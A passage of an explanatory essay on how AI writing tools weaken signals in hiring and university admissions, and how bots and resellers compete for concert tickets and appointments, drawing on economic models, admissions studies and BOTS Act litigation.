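Frankel and Kartik consider only rules that give each point a fixed value. Qian and Yu allow any rule, including several hurdles or a lottery. Each of their applicants has an observable quality, z, which sums up qualifications and work history, and a latent quality, x, which covers whatever else makes someone good at the job. The applicant also has a manipulation ability, θ, which only the applicant knows. The employer sees z and asks for a report, r, such as a letter or a take-home task, that makes a claim about x. The report costs the applicant

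c((r − x)₊/θ),

where (r − x)₊ is the amount by which the report exaggerates, or zero if it doesn't. Someone with twice the manipulation ability can exaggerate twice as much for the same cost. The cost function c rises ever more steeply, and getting the job is worth 1 to everyone.

If c squares its argument, the cost reaches 1 when the exaggeration equals θ, so an applicant can clear any bar up to x + θ without ending up worse off. Suppose that among people with the same record, latent quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 and manipulation ability is uniformly distributed over some range. The employer sets a bar that half of these people clear.

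| Width of the range of manipulation ability | Applicants with the highest latent quality who clear the bar | Applicants with the lowest latent quality who clear the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 55% | 45% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 49.5% |

Applicants' manipulation ability affects the results only through the width of its range. If a new AI tool adds 50 to everyone's ability, the employer can raise the threshold by 50 and get the same results.

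Suppose two applicants have the same record, but the first is ahead by 1 in latent quality and the second is ahead by 10 in manipulation ability. The second can produce any report the first can, with at most slightly more effort. Qian and Yu prove that no rule can make the first applicant's chance of getting the job more than c(1/10) higher than the second's, which is 1 percentage point if c(x) = x². As manipulation ability becomes more dispersed, gaps this large become normal, and the best rule approaches ranking applicants by record alone.

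An employer with 1,000 applicants and 50 interview places would then rank the applicants by qualifications and experience without asking for a letter, which would put newcomers at a disadvantage.

### An optional second track

An employer can still learn something from reports if manipulation ability has a ceiling. Suppose it runs from 1 to 11 and the employer sets the bar at 11.75. Even an applicant at the ceiling needs a latent quality of at least 0.75, so everyone who clears the bar is in the top quarter for quality. But hardly anyone clears it. An applicant with the highest latent quality needs a manipulation ability of at least 10.75, which only 2.5 per cent have. If the range were ten times as wide, with the bar again 0.75 above the ceiling, 0.25 per cent of applicants with the highest latent quality would clear it.

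Qian and Yu build a *dual-track* rule on this idea. The employer admits people with strong records without asking for a report, and lets some of the others qualify by meeting a very high standard. The rule's gain over ranking by record alone is roughly D/s, where s measures how much applicants vary in their ability to manipulate their materials and D depends on the job market. When s is large, no other rule does noticeably better.

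The gain may be tiny, though. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, it is about 0.01/s on a total value of 1.375, which is less than 0.1 per cent if s is 10. D is zero if manipulation ability has no upper limit. The rule looks better when dispersion is small. In another example, where the best manipulators are only twice as able as the worst, it selects much the same people as a more complicated rule found by computer.

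An employer with 50 interview places might give 47 to the applicants with the best records and reserve 3 for anyone else who completes a demanding optional assignment. The employer relies on unsuitable people deciding that the assignment isn't worth the effort. But applicants must be very good at both manipulation and the job to succeed this way, so the reserved places do little for an able applicant with no record and a poor chatbot.

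Qian and Yu judge a rule by the value of the resulting matches minus what applicants spend on reports. An employer that cares only about whom it hires has no reason to count that spending. It might pick 50 people by their records and then require each to write a case study so long that the effort cancels out almost all the benefit of the job. The employer would hire the same 50 people without the case studies, so it gains nothing by requiring them, but nothing in the model discourages it. In practice, the time it takes to read case studies used to discourage employers, and a gatekeeper agent that reads them for pennies weakens that restraint.

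### If AI helps weaker applicants most

The argument for ranking by record assumes that, among people with the same record, skill at manipulation is unrelated to latent quality. Qian and Yu give the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a CV with AI need not reflect how well they operate. The assumption is less convincing for a marketing or programming job that involves using AI. If the best candidates are also the best at using AI, an impressive report is still evidence in their favour.

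The evidence on writing tools points against Qian and Yu's assumption. Freelancer.com's button helped the workers with the most generic letters most, and Qian and Yu cite similar findings, though they note that none of these studies tests the assumption directly. Suppose the stronger applicants have a latent quality of 1 and a manipulation ability of 10, while the weaker ones have 0 and 11. Both groups can produce a report of 11, so the employer learns nothing, even though manipulation ability doesn't vary within either group. If the weaker applicants have a manipulation ability of 12, they can produce the more impressive reports. The employer can't solve this by preferring modest reports, because anyone can submit one and everyone would. The optional track could also backfire, since the applicants closest to the ceiling would tend to be the weaker ones.

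The damage measured so far is more limited. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that evaluators' accuracy fell by 4 to 9 per cent when applicants could use ChatGPT in the hiring and start-up experiments by Cowgill and colleagues. Losses of that size would justify giving letters less weight, but perhaps not ignoring them.

### Cheap tests for people without a record

An employer that ranks applicants by their record could give newcomers a test. Qian and Yu describe a model of this by Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy (2026), in *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* In the model, thorough evaluation is expensive, so the firm first uses applicants' experience and written materials to decide whom to evaluate. As AI makes the materials less informative, the firm relies more on experience and may reject newcomers who would have been good matches. A less expensive assessment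 before the full evaluation can give these newcomers a chance again.

In an invented example, a full evaluation costs a firm £200, and finding a suitable recruit is worth £1,000. If 30 per cent of experienced applicants are suitable but only 10 per cent of newcomers are, evaluating an experienced applicant brings in £300 on average, while evaluating a newcomer brings in £100, which is less than the evaluation costs. When letters were informative, a good one might have raised a newcomer's chance of being suitable to 25 per cent, which was enough to justify the cost. Without that information, the firm turns all the newcomers away.

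Now the firm gives 100 newcomers a test that costs £10 each. Nine of the 10 suitable people pass, as do 18 of the other 90. A third of those who pass are suitable, so it pays to evaluate all 27. The firm spends £1,000 on tests and £5,400 on evaluations to find recruits worth £9,000, leaving it £2,600 better off. The test would be worth giving at any price up to £36 per person.

The calculation fails if applicants can get an AI to take the test. If 72 of the 90 unsuitable people pass, only one in nine of those who pass is suitable, and evaluating them is no longer worthwhile. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) likewise argues on theoretical grounds that a test consisting only of routine work stops separating candidates once AI can do that work. It recommends redesigning tests around creative work, where stronger candidates can still do better.

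Employers can also supervise applicants while they take a test without AI. This makes everyone less able to manipulate their results and, more importantly, reduces the differences in that ability between applicants. Yao argues that banning AI from tests may restore a signal's value. Tests without AI suit jobs where people need to know things without looking them up. If the job involves using AI all day, an employer may learn more by supervising a test on which everyone uses the same AI tool.

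In hiring, an employer might evaluate experienced applicants as before and invite the others to a supervised half-hour test, telling them the pass mark in advance. But a supervised room may cost more than £36 per applicant, and applicants have to travel to it. Remote supervision is cheaper but probably easier to cheat. The model requires a test that is both cheap and hard to cheat on, which employers may struggle to find.

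### Unequal access to AI

Employers can't easily tell which applicants had a good AI tool, but they can try to give everyone the same help. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, began by testing how much the tool matters. They had several models rewrite 50 résumés from people in the right occupation and 50 from people in a different one, then scored the résumés with open-source screening software. For a product manager job, unqualified résumés rewritten by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as qualified résumés that hadn't been rewritten. The cheaper GPT-3.5 made little difference on average.

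Cohen and colleagues designed a *two-ticket* rule after finding that a second rewrite by the same model changed little. The employer runs every résumé through its own language model, scores both versions and keeps the higher score. Applicants who have already used a good model gain very little from this, while those who haven't can gain a lot.

The researchers tried this on 520 résumés from designers and project managers. They gave a random half of the applicants GPT-4o, which the employer also used, and the rest a weaker model or none. The pass mark was strict because the employer wanted to avoid passing unqualified people.

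| Tool available to the other half | Job | Qualified applicants who pass: usual rule | Two-ticket rule | Gap between the halves: usual rule | Two-ticket rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Project manager | 11% | 14% | 10 points | 5 points |
| None | Designer | 22% | 38% | 27 points | 1 point |
| GPT-3.5 | Project manager | 9% | 11% | 9 points | 8 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Designer | 26% | 30% | 15 points | 8 points |

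When the other half had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, the gap was already small and the rule barely changed it. The rule's benefit today therefore depends on how much better paid chatbots are than free ones at editing a CV, and on how many applicants use neither.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the rule narrows the gap without losing accuracy, provided the best pass mark stays the same. The best pass mark does stay the same if the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants use. A stronger model could lift unqualified applicants above the old pass mark, so the employer would have to raise it. The proof also assumes that rewriting changes a résumé's style but not its facts.

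An employer could add the extra rewrite to its screening software without asking applicants to do anything. The employer should also show recruiters the original, in case its model has invented a qualification. The rule might also reduce self-preference, because everyone would have a version written by the employer's model, but Cohen and colleagues didn't test that, and their scorer mostly compared words with the job description. The rule makes access fairer, but it can't recover what letters used to reveal about effort.

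### When the test affects what people learn

A screening rule can also influence how people prepare for a career. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models this in mathematics and theoretical science, where a strong paper used to show that its author understood the field. In the model, applicants have high, medium or low potential. Those with high or medium potential choose between studying deeply and using AI to write papers without understanding much. High-potential applicants produce many papers either way, while medium-potential applicants do so only with AI. Low-potential applicants produce few papers and have no understanding.

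Recruiters see whether an applicant has many papers or few, and whether the applicant passes a test of understanding, such as an interview. Applicants who understand their field always pass, but some who don't understand it also pass, by luck.

Suppose a job is worth 1, recruiters hire everyone who passes a test, and deep study lowers a medium-potential applicant's payoff by 0.4 compared with relying on AI. Studying nets 0.6. If the test catches 90 per cent of applicants who lack understanding, relying on AI nets 0.1 on average, so studying is better. If it catches 30 per cent, relying on AI nets 0.7 and medium-potential applicants stop studying.

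An accurate test does not guarantee that applicants will study deeply. If none of them do, everyone who passes was lucky, so recruiters are right to ignore passes. An applicant who did study would look the same as the lucky ones and wouldn't be hired either. The test's accuracy limits which outcomes are possible, but what applicants and recruiters expect of each other determines which one occurs.

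Pal and Park give figures for a population with 30 per cent high, 50 per cent medium and 20 per cent low potential, and a test that catches 90 per cent. When papers alone don't justify hiring someone, and recruiters value understanding enough, any of these outcomes can last:

| Who studies deeply | Whom recruiters hire | Hires who understand their field |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | – |
| High potential only | People with many papers who pass | 86% |
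| High and medium potential | Anyone who passes | 98% |
| Medium potential only | People with few papers who pass | 96% |

In the last outcome, recruiters take a long list of papers as a sign of shallow work. High-potential applicants can't avoid having a long list, so they don't study and nobody hires them. If papers alone justify a hire, recruiters ignore the test, and every applicant who can choose relies on AI.

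In simulations where applicants and recruiters copied whoever was doing better, they often settled on shallow study, especially when the test was inaccurate. Pal and Park therefore recommend that departments jointly commit to a rule in advance. They relate the model to a proposal by theoretical computer scientists that hiring committees read at most three works per applicant and hold *chalk talks*, in which candidates explain their work at a blackboard. The limit reduces the reward for volume, and the talks make the test more accurate.

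A department that adopted this would have to reject people who failed the talk, even if they had many publications. Applicants would also need to know that the talk was hard, because people won't study for a rigorous test if they believe it is easy. The model assumes that people never gain any understanding from using AI, so it probably exaggerates the conflict between writing papers with AI and learning the subject.

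## University admissions

When cover letters stop being informative, employers can rely on work history, which school leavers rarely have. Universities can look at their grades, but many applicants to selective courses have good ones, so some universities also ask for an essay. *Making Talk Cheap* names college essays, along with cover letters, as writing that used to serve as a signal because it took effort.

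### What essays revealed before ChatGPT

In Denmark, applicants rank up to eight degree programmes through a central website. Most programmes have two admission routes. The first uses only average school grades. The second, which applicants have to request separately, uses some mix of essays, tests, CVs, interviews and grades in particular subjects. Gandil and Leuven (2022), in *College Admission as a Screening and Sorting Device*, estimated that among people who only just got in, about 52 per cent of those who entered by the second route finished the programme, compared with 50 per cent of those who entered by the first.

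The extra information may explain little of this. People who also applied through the route with essays or tests, but got in on grades alone, were more likely to finish than people who had applied only on grades. Among people who had made the extra application, Gandil and Leuven found that the programmes' own assessments were no better than grade averages at predicting who would finish. The extra work seems to have helped mainly by putting off people who weren't very keen on the programme.

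Essays may be an exception. According to the paper's abstract, they were the only criterion that picked out better students from a given pool, but according to its conclusion, their benefit came from who applied. A chatbot that writes the essay removes the benefit whether it came from what readers learned from the text or from discouraging some people from applying. In the second case, a university could restore the effect with any demanding task that applicants have to do themselves, perhaps even one that nobody grades.

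Friedrich, Hackmann and colleagues (2024), in *Interdependent Values in Matching Markets*, found similar self-selection at Danish medical schools. At these schools, however, the applicants ranked higher were also less likely to drop out, so the schools' assessments did contain useful information. Gandil and Leuven cite less encouraging American research, in which requiring an essay reduced the number of applications but didn't make first-year students more likely to stay.

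Essays could also reflect applicants' backgrounds. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) describes models trained to predict from an essay whether its author had above-median grades or college-educated parents, or went to a private rather than a public school. Long before ChatGPT, an applicant with a private tutor or an attentive teacher could get several rounds of comments on a draft.

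### How many applicants use AI

Early estimates of AI use were fairly modest. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) cites a 2024 report in which 30 per cent of college applicants said they had used generative AI for their personal essays. A fifth of those had used it to produce a final draft. The paper also cites an estimate that 8 to 10 per cent of the text in essays sent to a competitive engineering school showed signs of AI in the year after ChatGPT's release.

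Isley and colleagues' own figures are much higher. They analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Applicants write five essays, and since 2023 they have had to sign a statement that they didn't use generative AI. The researchers ran the essays through a commercial detector and counted only those that it classified, with high confidence, as mainly AI-written. In 2025, 56 per cent of applicants submitted at least one such essay. The share was 69 per cent among international applicants and 39 per cent among domestic ones.

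The detector flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably explain little of this. The true figure may well be higher, because the count leaves out essays that AI only partly wrote.

Essay quality also rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially among international applicants. To measure it, the researchers had a language model score each essay on seven qualities, and weighted the scores to match the judgment of five admissions officers. Grammar, style and clarity improved more than substance, such as evidence of leadership. Some of the improvement may come from the useful kind of help, which lets a reader see past an applicant's English.

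AI-written essays are also more alike than human ones. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, compared 1,600 human admission essays with 1,000 that GPT-5-mini wrote for the same prompts. They measured how far each essay was from recurring clusters of ideas, and the human essays were about one standard deviation further away on average.

The human essays least like the AI's received higher creativity scores, and their writers had slightly higher SAT scores and college grades. This suggests that the human essays don't differ from the AI's simply because people have more bad ideas. Writers whose essays were one standard deviation further from the AI's had SAT scores a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average. The link is too weak for judging an individual applicant, and the paper hasn't been peer-reviewed. An applicant who gives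 a chatbot plenty of personal detail may also get a more distinctive essay.

### Whether AI essays help applicants get in

In the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds that Isley and colleagues studied, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage-point lower chance of admission, even though these essays were better. Most of that gap reflected other differences between applicants. After the researchers adjusted for about 400 characteristics, the gap was 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for the average AI user, who submitted 2.3 such essays. Among essays of similar measured quality, the gap was 2.6 points per essay.

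These estimates could still reflect an unmeasured factor. For instance, applicants who leave everything until the last night may use AI more and also submit applications that are weaker in ways that are hard to measure.

The programme didn't use detection software, so any penalty must have come from readers' own suspicions. In a test with equal numbers of human and AI essays, the detector had also flagged about 68 per cent of the essays that admissions officers thought were probably AI-written. If only a fifth of the essays were AI-written, officers with the same accuracy would be wrong about roughly two-thirds of the ones they suspected.

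The officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected were written by AI, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. Once the researchers accounted for suspicion, actual AI use had no detectable effect on marks. An applicant who naturally writes like a chatbot can therefore expect much the same penalty as someone who used one. The penalty also gives applicants who use AI a reason to make their text look more human, which is easier than giving up the tool.

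### What universities have changed

In a mid-2025 survey of 220 admissions officers at top colleges by the test-preparation company Kaplan, 68 per cent said they had no policy on AI in essays, 30 per cent banned it and 2 per cent allowed it (Shimabukuro, 2026). The University of Pennsylvania tells applicants that an essay isn't ready if they couldn't explain in conversation how they arrived at it. This standard is sensible but has little force unless someone has that conversation with the applicant.

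Some universities use AI themselves. Pennsylvania's staff use it to check that applications are complete and to standardise transcripts, and a person reviews any output that affects an applicant's file. Virginia Tech went further, announcing in 2025 that an AI model would score essays alongside one human reader, with a second person stepping in if the two scores differed too much. This saves staff time but doesn't make an essay harder to fake.

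In the master's programme study, the model's scores correlated fairly well with the officers' ratings (0.70), but the model was less harsh than the officers on essays they strongly suspected were written with AI. Replacing a human reader with a model like this would probably reduce the penalty for using AI.

The choice of model can also change who gets in. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025) had four language models act as admissions officers for invented applicants. The models gave a lot of weight to academic performance, but they also favoured applicants from poorer backgrounds. When the prompt didn't specify an acceptance rate, eligibility for a fee waiver multiplied an applicant's odds of admission by between 1.9 and 5.9, depending on the model. A university might approve of that preference, but it should adopt it deliberately, not as an accidental result of choosing a supplier.

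UCAS, which handles applications to British universities, has replaced its free-form personal statement with three set questions, starting with students entering in 2026. A chatbot can answer these questions as easily as it can write a free-form statement. The change mainly helps applicants who had nobody to tell them what a personal statement should contain.

Giving essays less weight is easy and leaves applicants less to fake, but it hurts those whose grades understate their ability. In Denmark, admission through the second route, which considers more than grades, raised marginal applicants' chances of finishing any degree by about 7 percentage points. For those admitted on their grade average, the gain was only 2.5 points, because more of them would have finished a degree elsewhere. A university that went back to grades alone would turn away some of the people who benefit most from a place.

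A live interview makes it harder for applicants to pass off a chatbot's work as their own, but it may not help universities choose better students. Gandil and Leuven found no evidence that interviews helped Danish programmes select students who would finish. The medical school at Odense cut its dropout rate substantially after 2002, when it added an interview and a knowledge test for applicants on the second route, but it isn't clear which of the two helped. The change also made applying more demanding for students.

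Odense's success came partly at the expense of its closest rival, Aarhus, where dropout rose among students who had preferred Odense. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that once Odense was better at spotting likely dropouts, a rejection from Odense became a stronger sign that an applicant would drop out, but Aarhus couldn't see which applicants Odense had rejected. Less motivated students may also have avoided Odense's extra work. If one university makes its admissions process hard to pass using AI, applicants who depend on AI may likewise end up at universities that haven't.

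Supervised tests are the hardest of these requirements to hand over to a chatbot. They also had the best results in the Danish data, where adding a test was associated with a 12-point higher completion rate among marginal entrants, apparently in large part because it attracted stronger applicants. MIT, Dartmouth and Harvard have all brought back required tests, though AI wasn't their main stated reason. Tests burden people who have to travel to them or can't afford to prepare, and they revive an older contest in which families pay for coaching.

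Universities could reduce the competition among applicants by ranking them less finely. *Pareto improvements in the contest for college admissions* (2026) estimates, using Turkish data, that giving the same rank to a large share of the lowest-performing students would make some students better off and none worse off. Students who shared a rank would no longer have to work so hard to get slightly ahead of each other.

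### A model of competition for PhD places

Many people who want to do an economics PhD now work first as low-paid research assistants, often for about two years, partly to earn a strong recommendation letter. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models how AI affects this pre-doctoral market. In the model, the number of PhD places is fixed, and only the assistants know whether their own ability is high or low. Professors write good or bad letters and have a reputation for honesty to protect. AI makes every professor and assistant more productive, which leads to more good letters.

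Suppose there are 100 places and 200 applicants with good letters, so each has a 50 per cent chance. If AI raises that number to 400, the chance falls to 25 per cent. Research assistants produce more research without necessarily being better off, and everyone would gain if professors could agree not to escalate. If AI helps all applicants equally, the admissions committee also has no reason to change how it ranks them.

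These results depend heavily on the assumptions, and Wang doesn't test them with data. The effect would be weaker if there were more PhD places or if professors demanded more before writing a good letter. AI may also help weaker assistants more than stronger ones. In that case, Wang argues, routine work such as data cleaning and literature reviews stops revealing ability, and professors have to base their letters on the assistants' original ideas. That could favour students from elite universities, which give more training in developing such ideas.

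The same kind of escalation can happen without AI. Wang cites research on the five leading economics journals, where submissions nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s. The acceptance rate fell from about 15 to 6 per cent, and the average paper became nearly three times as long.

Among other remedies, Wang proposes a short oral examination for a few randomly chosen candidates. This could work for undergraduate essays too. A university that can't interview 20,000 applicants could still call 500 and ask them about what they wrote, which would help enforce Pennsylvania's standard. The calls would deter applicants only if they knew about them in advance and a bad conversation had consequences.

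### Whether admissions escalate more slowly than hiring

The number of applications should grow more slowly in admissions than in hiring, at least where a central system limits it. Danish applicants can choose up to eight programmes without paying a fee, but three-quarters choose three or fewer and 3 per cent choose all eight. An automatic application service would add little there. It could still lead more people to use the second route. About 40 per cent of a typical programme's applicants use it now. If all of them did, programmes would have two and a half times as many applications to assess, and more if people also chose more programmes.

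American applicants have more room to increase the number of applications they send, because the Common Application lets them apply to many colleges through one website. Average yield, the share of admitted students who enrol, fell from 49 per cent in 2001 to 38 per cent in 2011, according to the National Association for College Admission Counseling. Colleges were therefore already finding it harder to tell which applicants wanted to come.

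Limiting how many applications each person can submit does little to slow the escalation in writing, and may even encourage it, since someone with only a few applications has more reason to polish each one. The yearly admissions cycle doesn't seem to slow it much either. Applicants get less frequent feedback than jobseekers, but rejection can set them back a year, which makes any advantage more attractive. At the master's programme, the share of applicants with an AI-written essay rose by about 20 percentage points a year despite the ban. The yearly cycle also slows universities' response, because they can usually change their requirements only once a year.

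Public accountability ought to make universities more careful than employers about automatic scoring, since they have to defend their decisions to families, politicians and courts. But it can push them away from evidence that is hard to fake. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik argue in *Test-Optional Admissions* (2024) that colleges make test scores optional partly to avoid criticism. A college that wants to admit someone with a low score over someone with a high one faces fewer objections if it never sees the low score. Colleges that respond this way may rely more on essays just as essays become less informative.

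## Tickets, restaurant tables and appointments

Unlike universities, which have to judge which applicants suit them, concert promoters only have to sell seats. Software has an advantage when places go to whoever is first, as with concert tickets, because it is faster than people.

A race develops when the price is below what many people would pay, new slots appear at a set moment, and whoever asks first gets one. Free appointments easily meet the first condition. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes resellers who charged up to $500 for appointments at German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. In China, resellers sold registration tickets for well-known hospitals at up to 50 times the official price, and others sold free appointments at Apple's service desks.

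Keeping the release time secret doesn't help. Software that checks the page all day will detect a new slot before a person does, so Hakimov and colleagues think an unannounced release can even favour resellers.

### How the resale margin pays for speed

Suppose a ticket costs £60 and resells for £90. This gap is realistic. *Ticket touting to be banned as Prime Minister accelerates law*, from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, cites competition regulator figures showing that typical mark-ups on British resale sites can exceed 50 per cent. The reseller keeps £25 per ticket after £5 in costs. If resellers can get 400 of the tickets, they are competing for £10,000 in profit.

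A reseller with no rivals needs to be only a little faster than the fans. If it has a rival, it could lose most of the 400 tickets by being a fraction of a second slower, so each reseller keeps paying for better software as long as each improvement is likely to bring in more than it costs. In the Tullock contest described earlier, five equally matched resellers would together spend £8,000 of the £10,000. Halving the margin to £12.50 would halve their spending, but doubling the price of speed would not reduce it unless the resellers slowed down so much that fans got more of the tickets.

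Fans can also get into an arms race with each other. Suppose there are no resellers, and 10,000 people each want one of 1,000 tickets that they value at £40 more than the price. Without agents, each person has a one-in-ten chance of getting a ticket. If a few people use an agent that doubles their chance, it is worth £4 to each of them, so buying it for £2 makes sense. Once everybody has an agent, the chance is one in ten again, and the fans have spent £20,000 on agents.

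Resale margins vary a great deal. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sued a ticket broker, Key Investment Group, and its allegations appear in the US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026). The FTC says that the broker and its affiliates made about $119,000 from 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, or $437 a ticket. They made about $21,000 from 1,530 tickets to a Bruce Springsteen concert, or $14 a ticket. (The ruling calls these sums revenue, but $14 looks more like profit.)

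A reseller loses money on unsold concert tickets but not on unsold free appointments, so they may as well book every slot and see how many they can sell. German consulates had fully booked calendars but many no-shows.

### Defences on the booking page

Booking sites mostly defend themselves with online queues, purchase limits, puzzles and checks on how visitors behave.

An online queue keeps a surge of buyers from overwhelming the site and lets them in by order of arrival. *Increasing Ticketing Allocative Efficiency Using Marginal Price Auction Theory* (2023) notes that most such systems require buyers to stay on the page, sometimes for hours. Waiting that long is hard for anyone who has to work that morning, but keeping an agent in the queue costs almost nothing.

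Purchase limits usually apply to each account, and one buyer may control many accounts. The FTC alleges that the defendants in the Key Investment case obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts. They allegedly used 49 of them to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit. That averages 5.6 tickets per account, so Ticketmaster could have enforced the limit on every account and still sold the group all 273 tickets. For a Springsteen concert with a four-ticket limit, the average was 5.5 tickets per account, so some accounts must have exceeded the limit.

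Human-verification puzzles, often called CAPTCHAs, are tasks meant to be easier for people than for software, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bicycle. As AI gets better at these tasks, sites have to make the puzzles harder, which shuts out some people with poor eyesight or little patience. Even a perfect puzzle would show only that a person was present, not whether that person had already bought tickets through another account or planned to use the tickets. Key Investment says it doesn't use bots, and if that is true, a puzzle would not have stopped it.

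Behaviour checks look for signs of automation, such as implausibly fast clicks or many purchases from one device. They can also flag families who share a computer and people who use disability software to fill in forms. An assistant booking one table for its owner may look much like a reseller's program making the first of fifty bookings.

Public offices have tried other fixes. The German Foreign Office waited before returning cancelled appointments to the website, added more slots, outsourced some of the work and handed out some appointments by email. Resellers were still active when Hakimov and colleagues wrote. In Berlin, a student start-up was selling appointments at city offices, and legal action against it failed. The authorities then offered more appointments and threatened the founders, who stopped for a while.

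### What the law forbids

The main American law is the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, known as the BOTS Act, though the word "bot" appears only in that acronym. The Act prohibits "any person" from circumventing a technological measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or keep the order of sale fair.

Key Investment relies heavily on that acronym in its defence. In July 2025 the company sued the FTC to head off a case, complaining that the agency equated the routine use of several accounts with running bots (TicketNews, 2025). The FTC filed its own case in August. In April 2026 the US District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the FTC's case, ruling that the Act covers people as well as software and applies regardless of how strictly the seller enforces its limits. One of the senators who drafted the law told the court much the same.

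The ruling doesn't establish that Key Investment broke the law. The company argues that Ticketmaster encouraged its purchases, a question the judge left for later. If the FTC is right, earlier enforcement had little effect on at least one defendant, who signed an agreement with Washington State in 2018 over his use of ticket-buying software.

In September 2025 the FTC and seven states also sued the seller, Ticketmaster, and its parent company, Live Nation. They alleged that the companies let brokers exceed ticket limits and earned $3.7 billion in resale fees between 2019 and 2024, according to *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026). The suit also accuses the companies of hiding fees until late in the purchase. In September 2026 a California judge declined to dismiss the suit, finding it plausible that Ticketmaster hadn't enforced its own policies, according to *Live Nation Can't Ditch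 FTC's Ticket Scalping Case* (Atkins, 2026).

Live Nation replies that the FTC is targeting it "for not perfectly blocking all ticket purchase abuse" (quoted in Eslinger, 2026, *Live Nation Says FTC Twists BOTS Act To Target Ticketmaster*). In November the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike out 10 of the companies' 12 defences. The FTC wants a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation wants one that October. The case could matter more than any lawsuit against a single broker, because a company that earns a fee each time a ticket is sold or resold has a weak incentive to stop brokers.

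The BOTS Act covers event tickets, not restaurant tables. A separate New York State law, in force since February 2025, bars third-party services from listing or selling a restaurant's reservations without the restaurant's written agreement. It does not restrict how diners make their own bookings.

Britain plans to ban reselling tickets to live events for more than their original price plus unavoidable fees. In December 2026 the government promised to introduce a bill within weeks. The bill, which isn't law yet, would also cap resale platforms' charges and bar people from reselling more tickets than they were entitled to buy. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to 10 per cent of their global turnover. The government had promised to let a parliamentary committee examine a draft before the bill was introduced but dropped that step to save time, according to TicketNews' *UK Fast-Tracks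 Ticket Resale Price Cap* (2026).

If everyone obeyed the rules, the margin in the £60 example would fall to zero and professional resellers would have no reason to pay for speed. The government expects the rules to save fans up to £112 million a year and cut the average resale price by £37, according to City AM's *Ticket tout bill branded as 'not enough' as Labour confirms crackdown*. The resale site viagogo warns that caps elsewhere have coincided with more fraud, because buyers move to unregulated channels. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable, and is part of the reason the bill covers social media companies. Another weakness is that platforms won't have to enforce the volume limit, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Ticket Touting To Be Banned Sooner Than Expected* (2026).

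A price cap doesn't end the race among fans. The ticket is still worth £40 more to them than it costs, so they have a reason to buy faster agents.

Resellers in Britain also buy up driving test slots. In November 2025 the government announced that only learners themselves would be able to book a car test, with the change due in spring 2026. This shuts out resellers, but also driving instructors who booked honestly for their pupils.

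### Whether a personal assistant counts as a bot

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to buy two concert tickets the moment they go on sale, and the limit is four. The assistant is a bot in the everyday sense, but whether the purchase violates the BOTS Act depends on whether anyone circumvented a protective measure. An assistant that waits in the queue and buys the tickets in its user's name doesn't obviously do that. One that gets past a check meant to admit only humans might, even if its user stays under the limit and plans to attend the concert.

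The Maryland ruling held that people can break the law without using bots, but it didn't settle whether everyone who uses a bot breaks it. Its reasoning suggests that courts will look at what the user circumvented rather than the type of software. A seller could also ban automated purchases in its terms, or give AI assistants a separate way to buy under the same limits.

The New York law doesn't stop an assistant from making one restaurant booking for its owner. The harm comes when thousands of owners use assistants this way, or when each assistant books several tables so that its owner can choose later. Laws against resale don't cover either problem, because nobody is reselling anything.

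### Collecting requests in batches

A booking system can instead remove the advantage of being fast. Hakimov and colleagues propose that the office collect requests over a period, such as a day, and allocate the slots together. A lottery decides if there are more requests than slots, and any cancelled slot goes into the next batch.

The model has one reseller and a number of people who each need an appointment. Suppose five people want four slots. Under first come, first served, the reseller is faster than everyone else and takes all four. Anyone who applies directly gets nothing, so everybody who values a slot at more than the reseller's price pays it. The office asks for a name with each booking, but the reseller can book a slot under an invented name, then cancel it and immediately rebook it for the customer.

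In the batch system, a slot goes to each request with probability

m/(d + a),

where m is the number of slots, d is the number of people who apply directly and a is the number of requests from the reseller. If all five people apply directly, each has a chance of 4/5. If one of them pays the reseller to apply for her, there are still five requests and her chance is still 4/5, so she has paid for nothing. The reseller could add 95 invented names and win nearly all the slots, but has no way to transfer them to customers, because a cancelled slot goes back into the lottery.

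Both the lottery and the name checks are necessary. If cancelled slots went into a later batch but the first request still won, people would hire the reseller to submit their requests first. If the office ran a lottery but never checked names, the reseller could enter many invented applicants and sell the slots those applicants won.

The reseller's one remaining threat is to flood the lottery unless somebody pays. In the model, only about one person pays in response, which usually isn't enough to cover the reseller's costs. Hakimov and colleagues add that requiring a small payment for each application would rule this strategy out.

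They tested the system on 240 people in Berlin, in 40 groups of one reseller and five appointment seekers. Each group played 40 rounds with four slots in each. All five seekers took part in half of the rounds and only three in the other half. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to a seeker, and the reseller paid 150 points to enter the market. Every group played each version of the game for five rounds and then went through them all again. These are the results from the second time:

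| Booking system | Active seekers | Resellers who entered | Reseller's average profit per round | Average seeker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 23 | 37 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | −20 | 55 |
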